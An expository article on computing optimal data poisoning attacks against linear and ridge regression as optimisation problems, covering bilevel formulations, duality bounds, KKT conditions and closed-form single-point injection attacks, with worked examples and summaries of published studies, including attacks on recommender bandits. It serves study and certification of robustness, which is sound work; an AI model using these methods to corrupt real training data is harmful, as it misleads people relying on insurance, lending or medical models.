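# Optimal data poisoning attacks on linear regression as convex optimisation

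## Linear regression, data poisoning and the vocabulary of optimisation

Data poisoning means altering the data used to train a statistical model so that the trained model benefits the attacker. The attacker need not break into anything, because many models retrain on records from customers, patients or sensors, and anyone who supplies some of those records can influence the model. Linear regression is one of the simplest models on which to study such attacks. It predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of other numbers, the features, and people use it to estimate insurance risk, assess loans and set doses of medicine. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) made what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression, using data from health care, lending and real estate.

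Because linear regression is so simple, we can ask not only whether poisoning works, but which of the alterations an attacker is allowed to make does the most damage. Finding it is an optimisation problem. Sometimes we can prove that a solution is the most harmful attack possible, but more often we can only find a good attack without ruling out a worse one.

### Fitting the line

Put the features of the n data points into the rows of a matrix X and their responses into a vector y. Ridge regression picks the coefficient vector β that minimises

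‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, of weight λ ≥ 0, on the squared length of β. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The expression is bowl-shaped in β, so its minimum lies where the gradient vanishes: −2X^T(y − Xβ) + 2λβ = 0. Rearranging gives

β = K^{-1}b, with K = X^T X + λI and b = X^T y.

Any positive λ makes K invertible. With λ = 0, K is invertible as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

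Three points, (1,1), (2,2) and (2,2), are enough to illustrate most of what follows. The first number is the feature and the second is the response. The line has no intercept, so it passes through the origin. Then K = 1 + 4 + 4 + λ = 9 + λ and b = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the slope is β = 9/(9 + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), β = 1 and the line fits the points exactly. With λ = 1, the slope falls to 0.9.

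That last figure depends on how the loss and penalty are scaled, which varies between papers. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) adds λ‖β‖² to a summed loss; its model is a relative of linear regression that predicts a probability. Jagielski and colleagues average the loss over the data points and multiply λ by half the squared length of β. On the three points, λ = 1 gives a slope of 0.9 with a summed loss, 0.75 with an averaged loss and the full squared length, and about 0.86 with an averaged loss and half the squared length. With an averaged loss, each injected point also increases the weight of the penalty relative to the summed errors, because it raises the count in the denominator. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues,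 2025) mixes the two conventions. It states an averaged loss but uses the closed form (X^T X + λI)^{-1}X^T y, which belongs to the summed one. Attacks reported at "the same λ" in different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

### What the attacker can do, and to what end

The attacker's mildest power is to change only the responses, replacing y with y + δ and leaving the features unchanged. This leaves K unchanged and shifts β in proportion to δ. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker can change the response of every real training point, within a budget.

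Jagielski and colleagues instead let the attacker inject q new points, choosing their features and responses within the range of the honest data. Each new point (x₀, y₀) adds x₀x₀^T to K and y₀x₀ to b. They note that earlier work rarely lets injected points exceed 20% of the training set, since an attacker typically controls only a small fraction of the sources.

An attacker who can edit features changes K and b together. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, model this as adding a rank-one matrix (one column times one row) to X, a form that also covers changing a single entry and adding or deleting a data point. Removing points means choosing a subset, which is a discrete problem. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, cap the number of items that differ between the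 original and altered data at B.

On the three-point example with λ = 0 the four powers look like this:

| Power | Alteration | K | b | New slope | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Change a response | third response from 2 to 5 | 9 | 15 | 5/3 | 4 |
| Inject a point | add (3,−3) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Edit a feature | third feature from 2 to −2 | 9 | 1 | 1/9 | 7.1 |
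| Remove a point | drop (1,1) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Removing points does not change the slope here because all the points lie on one line through the origin. With λ = 1, removing one of the twin points would lower the slope slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.83.

The last column, clean error, is the squared error of the poisoned model on the unaltered data. Raising it is one of three aims in this literature. Jagielski and colleagues call attacks with this aim availability attacks because they spoil predictions indiscriminately. For least squares, if β is the solution on the unaltered data and β̂ is the poisoned solution, the attack raises the clean error by (β̂ − β)^T X^T X (β̂ − β), which is 9(β̂ − 1)² for the three points.

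Other attackers care about the coefficients, because people read them as findings. Li and colleagues consider changing a single coefficient. Shrinking it makes a variable look irrelevant, enlarging it makes the variable look important, and flipping its sign reverses the apparent relationship. They also consider a stealthier attack that changes the other coefficients as little as possible. An attacker may also want to bring β̂ close to a complete target vector β*, and Mei and Zhu measure this closeness by the distance ‖β̂ − β*‖. In the table, injecting the point (3,−3) makes β̂ exactly equal to the target β* = 0.

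Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. Mei and Zhu admit that full knowledge of the algorithm is a strong assumption and defend it as a starting point. Jagielski and colleagues also consider an attacker who lacks the training data and must estimate the model from a substitute set. Assuming full knowledge is the cautious choice for bounding the possible damage, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more harm.

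### The attacker's problem

All these combinations fit one template. Let 𝒟 be the collection of data sets that the attacker can bring about within the budget, and let A measure success. The attacker solves

maximise A(β̂) over data sets (X, y) in 𝒟,
subject to: β̂ minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖².

Finding an optimal poisoning attack is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem is among the constraints of another. The upper-level problem is to choose the poisoned data, and the lower-level problem is to train the model on it. Mei and Zhu, who put training-set attacks in this form, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time. Particular bilevel problems can still be easy, depending largely on convexity.

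A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two points on it. A convex problem minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one (a convex function turned upside down), over a convex set. Every local optimum of such a problem is also a global one, so a search can stop once no nearby point is better. Training a ridge regression is a convex problem, but the attacker's problem in general is not.

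With the three points, injecting (3,−3) brings the slope to 0, and so does injecting its mirror image (−3,3), because x₀² and x₀y₀ are the same for both. The point halfway between them, (0,0), has no effect. A concave function cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both ends, so the attacker's objective is not concave. A gradient search that starts at (0,0) never leaves it, because the slope has zero derivative in every direction there.

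In the algebra, the trouble comes from products. Since training is convex and has no constraints of its own, its first-order condition can stand in for it without loss, and after one injection that condition reads

(9 + λ + x₀²)β̂ = 9 + x₀y₀.

For fixed data, this equation is linear in β̂ and training is convex in the coefficients. But the attacker also chooses x₀, so the term x₀ · x₀ · β̂ becomes a product of three variable factors. The ridge model of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues contains the same triple products. Extra variables can reduce these to products of two variables, but those products remain when all the factors are continuous. They also remain in logistic regression, where Costa and colleagues convert everything else into convex form.

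If the attacker can change only responses, the features are constants and these products disappear. The problem may still be nonconvex, because clean error is a convex function of β̂ and the attacker wants to maximise it, whereas a convex problem can maximise only a concave function. Convexity therefore depends on the attacker's aim as well as on what the attacker can change. Some problems that appear to have both difficulties nonetheless have an exact convex reformulation. This property is called hidden convexity, and Li and colleagues exploit it for a single injected point.

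### Ceilings on damage

Without such a reformulation, one can still bound the worst-case damage from below and above. The damage done by any known allowed attack is a primal bound, since the worst case is at least that bad. A dual bound is a proven upper limit on the damage any allowed attack can do. The difference between the two bounds is called the gap, and a gap of zero proves that the attack giving the primal bound is optimal.

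Ceilings usually come from a relaxation, an easier problem that permits everything the original permits and more. Suppose the attacker may inject one point with both coordinates between −4 and 4, λ is 0, and damage means the fall in the slope, 1 − β̂. The point (3,−3) does damage 1. The slope after an injection is (9 + x₀y₀)/(9 + x₀²). A relaxation can ignore the fact that x₀ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and let x₀y₀ take any value from −16 to 16 and x₀² any value from 0 to 16, independently. The lowest ratio is then (9 − 16)/(9 + 0) = −7/9, so no allowed point does more damage than 16/9, or about 1.78, which is 0.78 more than (3,−3) does.

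A better attack, the point (4,−4), brings the slope to −7/25. The damage is then 1.28, which narrows the gap to 0.50. Calculus shows that no attack does better, so the gap remains because the ceiling is too high. It is based on an impossible point whose x₀ is zero in one place and 4 in the other. One remedy is to split the problem by the size of x₀. If x₀ lies between −2 and 2, the same relaxation gives a ceiling of 12/13, below the 1.28 already achieved, so that region can be ruled out. In the remaining region x₀² is at least 4, and the ceiling falls to 20/13, about 1.54. Further splitting brings it as close to 1.28 as one likes. Solvers for hard optimisation problems use the same principle, called branch and bound.

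An open gap is therefore a limit on how far the attack might fall short of the best one, and the true shortfall may be smaller. *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge book on mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), calls the common name "optimality gap" slightly misleading because the gap is a worst-case estimate. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* support article describes runs in which that commercial solver finds the optimum early and spends the rest of its time pushing the dual bound towards it. The gap as a percentage also depends on the divisor. The final gap of 0.50 before the split is 28% of the dual bound, which the Cambridge chapter divides by, and 39% of the best solution's value, which Gurobi's *MIPGap* reference page uses. By default, Gurobi stops with an "optimal" result once its ratio falls below one in ten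 thousand.

Lagrangian duality is a systematic way to find upper bounds on a maximum. Suppose the attacker maximises damage f(z) over alterations z that satisfy g(z) ≤ 0. For any multiplier μ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is f(z) − μg(z). When z is allowed, −μg(z) is nonnegative, so the Lagrangian is at least f(z). Its maximum over all z, allowed or not, is therefore an upper bound on the damage, written D(μ). This result is called weak duality. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, states it for minimisation, where the bounds are lower bounds, and stresses that it holds for both convex and nonconvex problems. Finding the lowest upper bound D(μ) is the dual problem, which is convex even when the original problem is not.

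Take the attacker who can change the third response by some δ with δ² ≤ 9 and wants a large clean error. The new slope is 1 + 2δ/9 and the clean error 4δ²/9, so the Lagrangian is

4δ²/9 − μ(δ² − 9) = (4/9 − μ)δ² + 9μ.

If μ is below 4/9, this grows without limit and the ceiling is useless. Otherwise the maximum is 9μ, and the lowest ceiling, at μ = 4/9, is 4. The change δ = 3 produces a clean error of exactly 4, so the attack is optimal. The value μ = 4/9 is its optimality certificate, because anyone can use it to repeat the two lines above and confirm that no allowed change does more harm, without knowing how the attacker found δ.

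Strong duality holds when the lowest ceiling equals the true optimum, as it does here. Convex problems usually have this property. A standard guarantee is Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy the inequality constraints strictly. Convexity alone is not enough, as *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) shows with the problem of minimising e^{−x} subject to x²/y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. The first constraint forces x to be 0, so the optimum is 1, but the best floor from duality is 0. Strong duality also holds for the response attack just described, even though it is not convex as written. The attack has a quadratic objective and a single quadratic inequality, and Iancu notes that strong duality holds for such problems whenever Slater's condition does.

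The KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, list what an optimum must satisfy under conditions of this kind: the point satisfies the constraints, the multipliers are nonnegative, a multiplier is positive only where its constraint holds with equality, and the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero. For convex problems they are also sufficient, since Freund (2004) proves in *Duality Theory of Constrained Optimization* that a point and multipliers that satisfy them are optimal for the original problem and its dual, with no gap between the two optimal values. In a nonconvex problem, a point can satisfy them without being optimal. In the response attack, δ = 3 with μ = 4/9 meets all the conditions, but so does δ = 0 with μ = 0, which changes nothing.

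A dual bound gives a defender a limit on the damage any attack can do. In the injection example, even the crude ceiling of 1.78 guarantees that one added point within the stated range cannot push the slope below −0.78. The guarantee holds only for the attacker's assumed power and budget, so it no longer applies if the attacker can add a second point. A primal bound alone shows only that some damage is possible. If the best known attack is weak, it could be because the regression is robust or because the search for attacks was poor.

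Attacks are therefore called "optimal" on evidence of very different strength. The strongest is a theorem that identifies the best attack for every data set of some type. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) contains proofs of this kind for lines that predict a key's rank in a sorted list. A certificate of optimality for one data set is equally strong, but only for that data set. If a solver stops before closing the gap between its attack and its dual bound, the bound shows only that the attack falls short of the best by at most that gap. A converged local search shows less, typically only that first-order conditions hold, which can mean very little, as the do-nothing attack above shows. In a paper whose title begins with "Optimal", Li and colleagues prove global optimality for one injected point aimed at one coefficient,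 but only convergence to a critical point for rank-one edits. Mei and Zhu's title also uses the word, although, as Costa and colleagues point out, their computed attack on logistic regression came with no certificate of global optimality. Audits of published regressions look for a few observations whose removal overturns a finding. A successful removal proves that the finding is fragile, since anyone can rerun the regression without those rows, but proving that the set is the smallest possible requires a lower bound on the number of removals needed.

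## Changing only the responses: the cases that are convex or nearly so

Since K stays fixed when only the responses change, replacing y with y + δ gives

β̂ = K^{-1}X^T(y + δ) = β + Mδ, with M = K^{-1}X^T.

The matrix M depends only on the features and λ, so the attacker can compute it once, before choosing δ. In the three-point example with λ = 0, M is the single row (1, 2, 2)/9. Adding 1 to the third response raises the slope by 2/9, regardless of any changes to the other two. Replacing the training step with this formula turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimisation problem over δ. How hard that problem is depends on the attacker's aim and the shape of the budget.

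### Moving one coefficient or one prediction

To raise coefficient j, the attacker maximises m_j · δ, where m_j is the j-th row of M. If δ can have length at most η, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m_j · δ ≤ ‖m_j‖‖δ‖, shows that the best choice points along m_j and raises the coefficient by η‖m_j‖. For the three points, the row has length 1/3, so with η = 1 the attacker can raise the slope from 1 to 4/3 by adding 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 to the responses. With λ = 1 and the same η, the row is (1, 2, 2)/10, its length is 0.3, and the attacker can raise the slope from 0.9 to 1.2.

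For least squares, the standard error of the coefficient is ‖m_j‖ times the estimated noise level s. A change of length η can therefore move any chosen coefficient by η/s standard errors. With 1,000 responses, a change of length 2s is about 0.06s per response (as a root mean square), but it can move the coefficient by two standard errors, which is often the difference between a significant finding and none. The best δ is a weighted sum of the feature columns, so it changes the fitted values but leaves the residuals and s the same.

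Other budgets are just as easy to handle. If each response can move by at most 1, the slope in the example can rise by up to the sum of the entries of M, 5/9. If only one response can move, by at most 1, the slope can rise by up to the largest entry, 2/9. If k responses can move, the attacker changes the k whose entries in M are largest in absolute value. This is optimal because the contributions add up, even though the set of allowed changes is not convex. With k = 1, for example, the midpoint between a change to the first response and a change to the second alters both.

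The prediction for a new point x is also linear in the responses, with weights z = x^T M. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses this to decide whether errors in the training responses could shift a prediction too far. The paper is mainly about biased or careless labelling rather than attacks, but the mathematics is the same. The user specifies how many responses may be wrong (k), how far each may be off in either direction, and the largest tolerable shift in the prediction (ε). For each response, the algorithm computes the most that changing it could raise the prediction, then adds the k largest values to find the maximum total rise. It finds the maximum fall in the same way. With weights (−1, 2), responses (3, 4) and at most one response wrong by up to 1, the prediction is 5 and can range from 3 to 7. If the whole range lies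 within ε of the original prediction, the prediction is certified; if not, the algorithm has found changes to the responses that shift it by more than ε.

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to classification by putting a cut-off on the regression's output. On Income, a data set with 26,153 training records used to predict whether a person in Wisconsin earns over $50,000, 18.6% of test predictions could change class if up to 0.25% of the training labels were flipped, and 49.3% could if up to 1% were. At the 1% level, the figure was 27.2% on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, and 15.6% on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. These rates allow each test point its own worst set of flips, so a single alteration of the data may not change all of those predictions at once.

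For predicting the income itself, with ε = $2,000, the result depended strongly on the size of the errors. If recorded incomes could be off by $1,000 each, 97.1% of predictions were certifiably stable even with 10% of the records wrong. If they could be off by $10,000, only 3.6% were, with 2% of the records wrong. Because the predictions are linear in the recorded incomes, only the ratio of the error size to ε matters.

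The exact test has to be run from scratch for every test point. For large batches, Meyer and colleagues also use a relaxation that computes the range of each coefficient separately and treats the ranges as independent. The highest value of one coefficient and the lowest of another may require incompatible alterations, so the relaxation can certify that a prediction is robust but cannot show that one is vulnerable. On 10,000 Income test points it took 22 seconds, compared with 442.5 seconds for the exact test. The loss of precision was small on COMPAS and large on the digits.

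*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) uses the same sorting algorithm to choose which k labels to change. A mixed-integer solver proved prohibitively slow for this. On US mortgage applications, 38.7% of test decisions could flip if 1% of the labels were wrong. Both papers mistakenly print the ridge formula with −λI instead of +λI.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

An attacker with a target β* in mind can ask for the shortest δ that produces it:

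minimise ‖δ‖² subject to β + Mδ = β*.

This is a convex quadratic program, meaning a convex quadratic objective with linear constraints, so any point that satisfies its KKT conditions is optimal. For least squares the solution is δ = X(β* − β), which means the attacker adds to each response the change in its fitted value. In the example, reaching β* = 0 takes δ = −(1, 2, 2), of length 3, which makes every response zero. A ridge penalty doesn't change that length, because a zero slope requires X^T(y + δ) = 0 for every λ. It does increase the length needed to move the slope away from zero, and reaching a slope of 2 takes a δ of length 3 with λ = 0 and about 3.67 with λ = 1.

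Often the attacker only needs one option to score higher than the others, so the equation becomes a set of inequalities. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies a system that repeatedly picks one of several options, such as news articles, for a user described by a feature vector, and then observes a reward, such as a click. The system fits one ridge regression per option and picks the option with the highest score, which is the predicted reward plus a bonus for options it has tried little on similar users. The attacker can alter past rewards and wants the system to show a chosen article to a chosen user. The bonus depends only on features, so altering rewards doesn't change it, and requiring the chosen article's score to exceed every other article's by at least a given margin is a linear constraint on the alterations. Finding the smallest alteration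 is again a convex quadratic program.

Ma and colleagues also characterise when no alteration works. The user's features must be orthogonal to those of every past user who saw the target article and, for at least one rival article, to those of every past user who saw that rival. The predicted rewards for both articles are then zero whatever the attacker changes, and the attack fails if the rival's bonus is large enough. This practically never happens when there is plenty of past data.

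In simulations with five options, ten features and 1,000 past rewards, all 100 attacks targeted the option with the lowest score, and all succeeded. The median change to the reward vector was 0.26 times the length of the vector itself, which the paper describes as manipulating about 26% of the rewards. But this is a ratio of lengths and does not measure how many rewards were changed. An attack of this kind usually makes small changes to many rewards.

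One of their trials illustrates the KKT conditions. The five scores were 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack, and 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604 after it. The attack raised the second option and lowered the third and fifth until they trailed it by exactly the 0.001 margin. It left the first and fourth unchanged because, with the second at 0.605, their constraints were slack and their multipliers were therefore zero.

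A second test used click records from Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles and 8,000 past visits. Each reward records whether the user clicked, so an altered reward must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem combinatorial. Ma and colleagues solved a relaxation that allowed any value between 0 and 1, then tried 10,000 cut-offs for rounding the result. For three target users the attack needed 82, 9 and 19 flips, at most about 1% of the records. The certificate of optimality covers only the relaxed problem. Each flip adds exactly 1 to the squared length of the change, so the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the number of flips. Ma and colleagues don't report this bound, so it is unclear whether fewer flips would have been enough.

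*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) uses the same kind of program, although the attack is not, strictly speaking, on training. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. The model is fixed, and the attacker falsifies the recent values fed into it to pull the forecasts towards a target series. The forecasts are linear in those inputs, so minimising their squared distance from the target, with linear limits on the changes, is a convex quadratic program.

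In a test on 2014 US natural gas prices, one attacker wanted two spikes in a ten-day forecast and another wanted two dips. Both could only inflate past values, by a total of 0.1. The first got both spikes, while the second got the later dip but largely missed the earlier one. The solver finds the true optimum, so this failure was due to the constraints rather than a poor search.

The linear structure is lost when the victim trains the model on the falsified series, because the changes then affect X as well as the responses. With a model that looks back two steps, for example, changing the third of six values alters one response and two rows of X. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) handle this case by gradient search in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*.

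### Raising the clean error

Maximising the clean error is not a convex problem, but under a length limit it can still be solved exactly.

In least squares, the simplest case, the summed squared error on the unaltered training data rises by δ^T H δ, where H = X(X^T X)^{-1}X^T projects δ onto the space of possible fitted values. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the rise is at most the squared length of δ, and therefore at most η². Any δ of length η in that space achieves this maximum. With η = 3, both −(1, 2, 2) and +(1, 2, 2) bring the clean error of the three points to 9, whereas changing only the third response by 3 brings it to 4.

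Ridge regression adds a linear term. Write r = y − Xβ for the residuals before the attack and S = XK^{-1}X^T. The clean error is

‖r − Sδ‖² = ‖r‖² − 2λβ^T K^{-1}X^T δ + δ^T S²δ.

The middle term comes from the ridge equation X^T r = λβ and vanishes when λ = 0. It increases the damage from attacks that push the coefficients in the same direction as the penalty. With λ = 1 and a limit of 1, the attacker can raise the slope from 0.9 to 1.2, which gives a clean error of 0.36, or lower it to 0.6, which gives 1.44. Both are local maxima, so a local search that starts on the wrong side finds an attack that does only a quarter of the possible damage.

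Maximising a quadratic over a ball is known as the trust-region problem, after a family of algorithms that trust a quadratic approximation only within a certain distance. Write the objective as δ^T Aδ + 2g^T δ plus a constant. A δ of length η is optimal exactly when some multiplier μ ≥ 0 satisfies

(μI − A)δ = g, with μ at least as large as every eigenvalue of A.

The equation is the usual first-order condition. The requirement on μ makes the Lagrangian concave, so a point satisfying the equation maximises it over all δ, and weak duality then shows that the point is globally optimal for the attack problem. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of A is 0.81. Both attacks satisfy the KKT conditions, but the downward attack passes the eigenvalue test with μ = 1.08 while the upward attack fails it with μ = 0.54, so the multiplier is enough to distinguish them. At μ = 1.08 the dual bound is exactly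 1.44.

Strong duality therefore holds here too. *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (Wang, 2014) derives it from the S-lemma, a theorem about when one quadratic inequality implies another. An eigenvalue decomposition of A usually reduces the problem to a search for the single number μ.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, apply these results to label propagation, which spreads a few known labels across a network of similar points. Its predictions are also linear in the known labels. If the attacker wants to move the predictions as far as possible from their original values, the objective has no linear term, and the best δ is the top singular vector of the prediction matrix, scaled to the limit. If the attacker wants to maximise the error against the true labels, the objective gains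 a linear term and the problem is a trust-region one. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient steps reach the global optimum if they start in the direction of the linear term. On the three points with λ = 1, that direction is downward, which leads to the better attack.

### A separate limit on each response

Suppose instead that each response can move by at most c. The allowed changes now form a box, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every response has moved up or down by c. For the three points with c = 1 and λ = 0, the best corners are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), which raise the clean error by 25/9. With n responses there are 2^n corners.

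Finding the optimal attack on responses is NP-hard in general. *Convex Discrete Optimization* notes that maximising a convex quadratic form over vectors of zeros and ones is NP-hard when the rank of its matrix can grow, and an attack on responses can encode any such problem. Suppose each training point has its own feature, so that X is the identity matrix and β̂ = y + δ, and the attacker can raise each response by at most 1. The damage is measured on separate validation points with features W and responses Wy, where W can be any matrix. The clean model has no error on these points, and the poisoned model has an error of ‖Wδ‖².

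That construction needs as many features as data points. When the number of features d is fixed, the damage depends on δ only through the d coefficients, so far fewer corners can be optimal. Let g be the gradient of the damage with respect to β̂ at an optimal corner. By convexity, that corner also maximises the linear function g · Mδ, which is the sum of δ_i(x_i · w) with w = K^{-1}g. So the attacker raises the responses of points on one side of a plane through the origin and lowers those on the other side. Trying every split of the data by such a plane must therefore find the optimum.

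Soltanalian and Mousavi (2026), in *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization*, bound the number of splits by 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This bound grows like n^{d−1}. They credit earlier work with the result that such problems are tractable at fixed rank, and they extend the argument from pure quadratics to other convex functions, which covers ridge's linear term. With two features there are at most 2n candidates, and a single sweep through the points in order of angle checks them all. For 100 points, the bound is 9,902 candidates with three features but about 3.8 trillion with ten, so an algorithm that is polynomial for fixed d is useful only when d is very small.

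### Adding an absolute-value penalty

All of this relies on the formula β̂ = β + Mδ, which holds for least squares and ridge but not for every linear model. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Mattia Solla and Johannes Royset poison a regression with an elastic-net penalty, which is λ₁ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values plus ½λ₂ times the sum of their squares. The absolute-value term sets some coefficients to exactly zero. β̂ changes linearly with δ as long as the pattern of positive, negative and zero coefficients stays the same, but a different formula applies when the pattern changes.

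The consequences appear even with one feature, if we fit the three points with the penalty 6|β| and no squared term. The slope is then zero whenever X^T(y + δ) lies between −3 and 3. Otherwise, it is X^T(y + δ) moved 3 towards zero and divided by 9. The clean slope is 2/3. Pushing the responses along −(1, 2, 2) brings it to zero at length 2, compared with length 3 for least squares. The slope stays at zero until length 4, then turns negative. The clean error rises from 1 to 9 at length 2, stays at 9 until length 4, and reaches 16 at length 5. A convex function cannot rise, level off and rise again, so neither the trust-region conditions nor the corner argument applies. A gradient search can also stop on the flat stretch, where every derivative is zero.

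Solla and Royset use simulated data with 50 features, a limited number of which matter, and 100 training points in the main comparison. The attacker tries to cause a large error on 100 known validation points, and the squared changes to the responses can total at most 100. They put this limit at about 3% of the squared length of the response vector, so the change can be up to about a sixth as long as the vector. Their algorithm smooths the training problem, samples gradients near the current attack, and moves in a direction that improves the attack according to all of them.

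Averaged over five data sets, the mean squared validation error rose from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm. The paper describes this as more than double, though most versions fall slightly short of that. Summed over the validation points, the error rose by roughly 750 to 850 on a budget of 100. The least-squares cap of one unit of error per unit of squared change doesn't apply in this setting, where the error is measured on other points and the clean model already makes mistakes on them. Sampling 5 gradients per step instead of the 101 that the theory requires did equally well and cut the time from 34.3 seconds to 2.9.

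How close these attacks come to the worst case is unknown. The convergence theorems guarantee only stationary points, and the experiment has no dual bound. The attacks are compared only with the best of 2,000 random alterations, which reached 11.3. That is a weak baseline, because in 100 dimensions even the closest of 2,000 random directions typically lies about 70 degrees from any given direction. Solla and Royset fix λ₁ at about 20. At λ₁ = 0 the same experiment would be a trust-region problem, whose exact optimum would show how much damage their algorithm misses in that case.

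## Injecting points under a size limit: an exact solution

When the attacker adds a point, its features enter K, and the products that were absent from response attacks return. Even so, Li and colleagues derive a closed form for the best attack on one coefficient when the attacker knows all the data and adds a single point (x₀, y₀) with ‖x₀‖² + y₀² ≤ η². They call the size of the point its energy, which here means the squared length ‖x₀‖² + y₀². The model has no intercept.

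### From a bilevel problem to an eigenvalue

The new point adds x₀x₀^T to K. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change of this kind:

(K + x₀x₀^T)^{-1} = K^{-1} − K^{-1}x₀x₀^T K^{-1} / (1 + x₀^T K^{-1}x₀).

Multiplying by the new right-hand side, b + y₀x₀, gives the poisoned coefficients:

β̂ = β + K^{-1}x₀ (y₀ − x₀^T β) / (1 + x₀^T K^{-1}x₀).

The factor y₀ − x₀^T β is the clean model's error on the new point, so a point that already fits the model exactly leaves the coefficients unchanged. The denominator grows with the size of the new point's features, which limits what the attacker gains by moving the point further out. In the three-point example, the point (3,−3) has an error of −6, K^{-1}x₀ is 1/3 and the denominator is 2, so the slope falls by 1.

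Let a be the i-th column of K^{-1} and stack the new point into one vector u = (x₀, y₀). The change in coefficient i is then a ratio of two quadratic functions of u, and the attacker who wants to lower the coefficient solves

minimise ½u^T H u / (1 + x₀^T K^{-1}x₀) subject to ‖u‖² ≤ η².

The matrix H has −(aβ^T + βa^T) in its upper left block, a in the last column, a^T in the last row and 0 in the lower right corner. The constraints no longer contain the training problem, but the ratio is not convex.

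To get rid of the ratio, Li and colleagues use a change of variables that Beck and Teboulle (2010), in *On Minimizing Quadratically Constrained Ratio of Two Quadratic Functions*, analyse in general. Write u = z/s, where s is a new nonzero number, and let z_x be the feature part of z. The ratio becomes ½z^T H z / (s² + z_x^T K^{-1}z_x). Multiplying z and s by the same number changes neither u nor the ratio, so we can scale them to make the denominator 1. That fixes s² = 1 − z_x^T K^{-1}z_x, and the length limit ‖z‖² ≤ s²η² becomes a condition on z alone. The problem is now

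minimise ½z^T H z subject to ½z^T D z ≤ η²,

where D is twice the identity matrix, plus 2η²K^{-1} in the block for the features.

The substitution requires checking that no solution has s = 0, which would correspond to an infinitely long point. Beck and Teboulle give conditions that rule this out. With a length limit it cannot happen, because s = 0 forces z = 0, which makes the denominator 0 instead of 1.

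The remaining problem has a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint. It is still not convex, because H has a negative eigenvalue, but strong duality holds. The Lagrangian is ½z^T H z + μ(½z^T D z − η²), and its gradient is zero when (H + μD)z = 0. (Li and colleagues write this multiplier as λ, which is unrelated to the ridge penalty.) If μ were 0, Hz would be 0 and the attack would achieve nothing, so μ is positive and the best attack uses the whole budget. Since z is not zero, H + μD must be singular, so −μ is a negative eigenvalue of D^{-1/2}HD^{-1/2}.

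Li and colleagues show that this matrix has exactly one negative eigenvalue ξ₋ and one positive eigenvalue ξ₊, and that all the others are zero. Only one multiplier can satisfy the first-order conditions, whereas a nonconvex problem usually leaves several candidates to compare. The eigenvector of ξ₋ gives the injected point, and the lowest value the coefficient can reach is β_i + η²ξ₋. The same calculation with ξ₊ gives the highest value, β_i + η²ξ₊. An attacker who wants the coefficient to look irrelevant can make it zero if zero lies between these two values. One who wants it to look important picks whichever value is further from zero. Ridge regression changes only K in the derivation.

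### The three points with a budget of 3

With η = 3 and λ = 0, H has rows (−2/9, 1/9) and (1/9, 0), and D is diagonal with entries 4 and 2. The two eigenvalues are −0.0759 and 0.0203. The lowest reachable slope is therefore 1 − 9 × 0.0759 = 0.317, which the attacker gets by injecting (2.42, −1.77) or (−2.42, 1.77). The highest is 1.183, reached by injecting (1.03, 2.82).

The attacker can lower the slope almost four times as far as they can raise it. A point with a large feature value pulls the slope towards zero even when its response is zero. For example, injecting (3, 0) halves the slope. Injection is also weaker here than changing the existing responses, since an attacker who can spread a change of length 3 over those responses can move the slope anywhere from 0 to 2.

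The multiplier μ = 0.0759 is the optimality certificate. It makes H + μD positive semidefinite, with one eigenvalue equal to zero, so ½z^T(H + μD)z is never negative. The Lagrangian is then at least −9μ = −0.683 for every z, and weak duality says that no allowed point lowers the slope by more than that. In this small case we can do the same check on the original variables. Since x₀² + y₀² ≤ 9,

9 + x₀y₀ − 0.317(9 + x₀²) ≥ 0.366x₀² + x₀y₀ + 0.683y₀² = (0.605x₀ + 0.826y₀)² ≥ 0,

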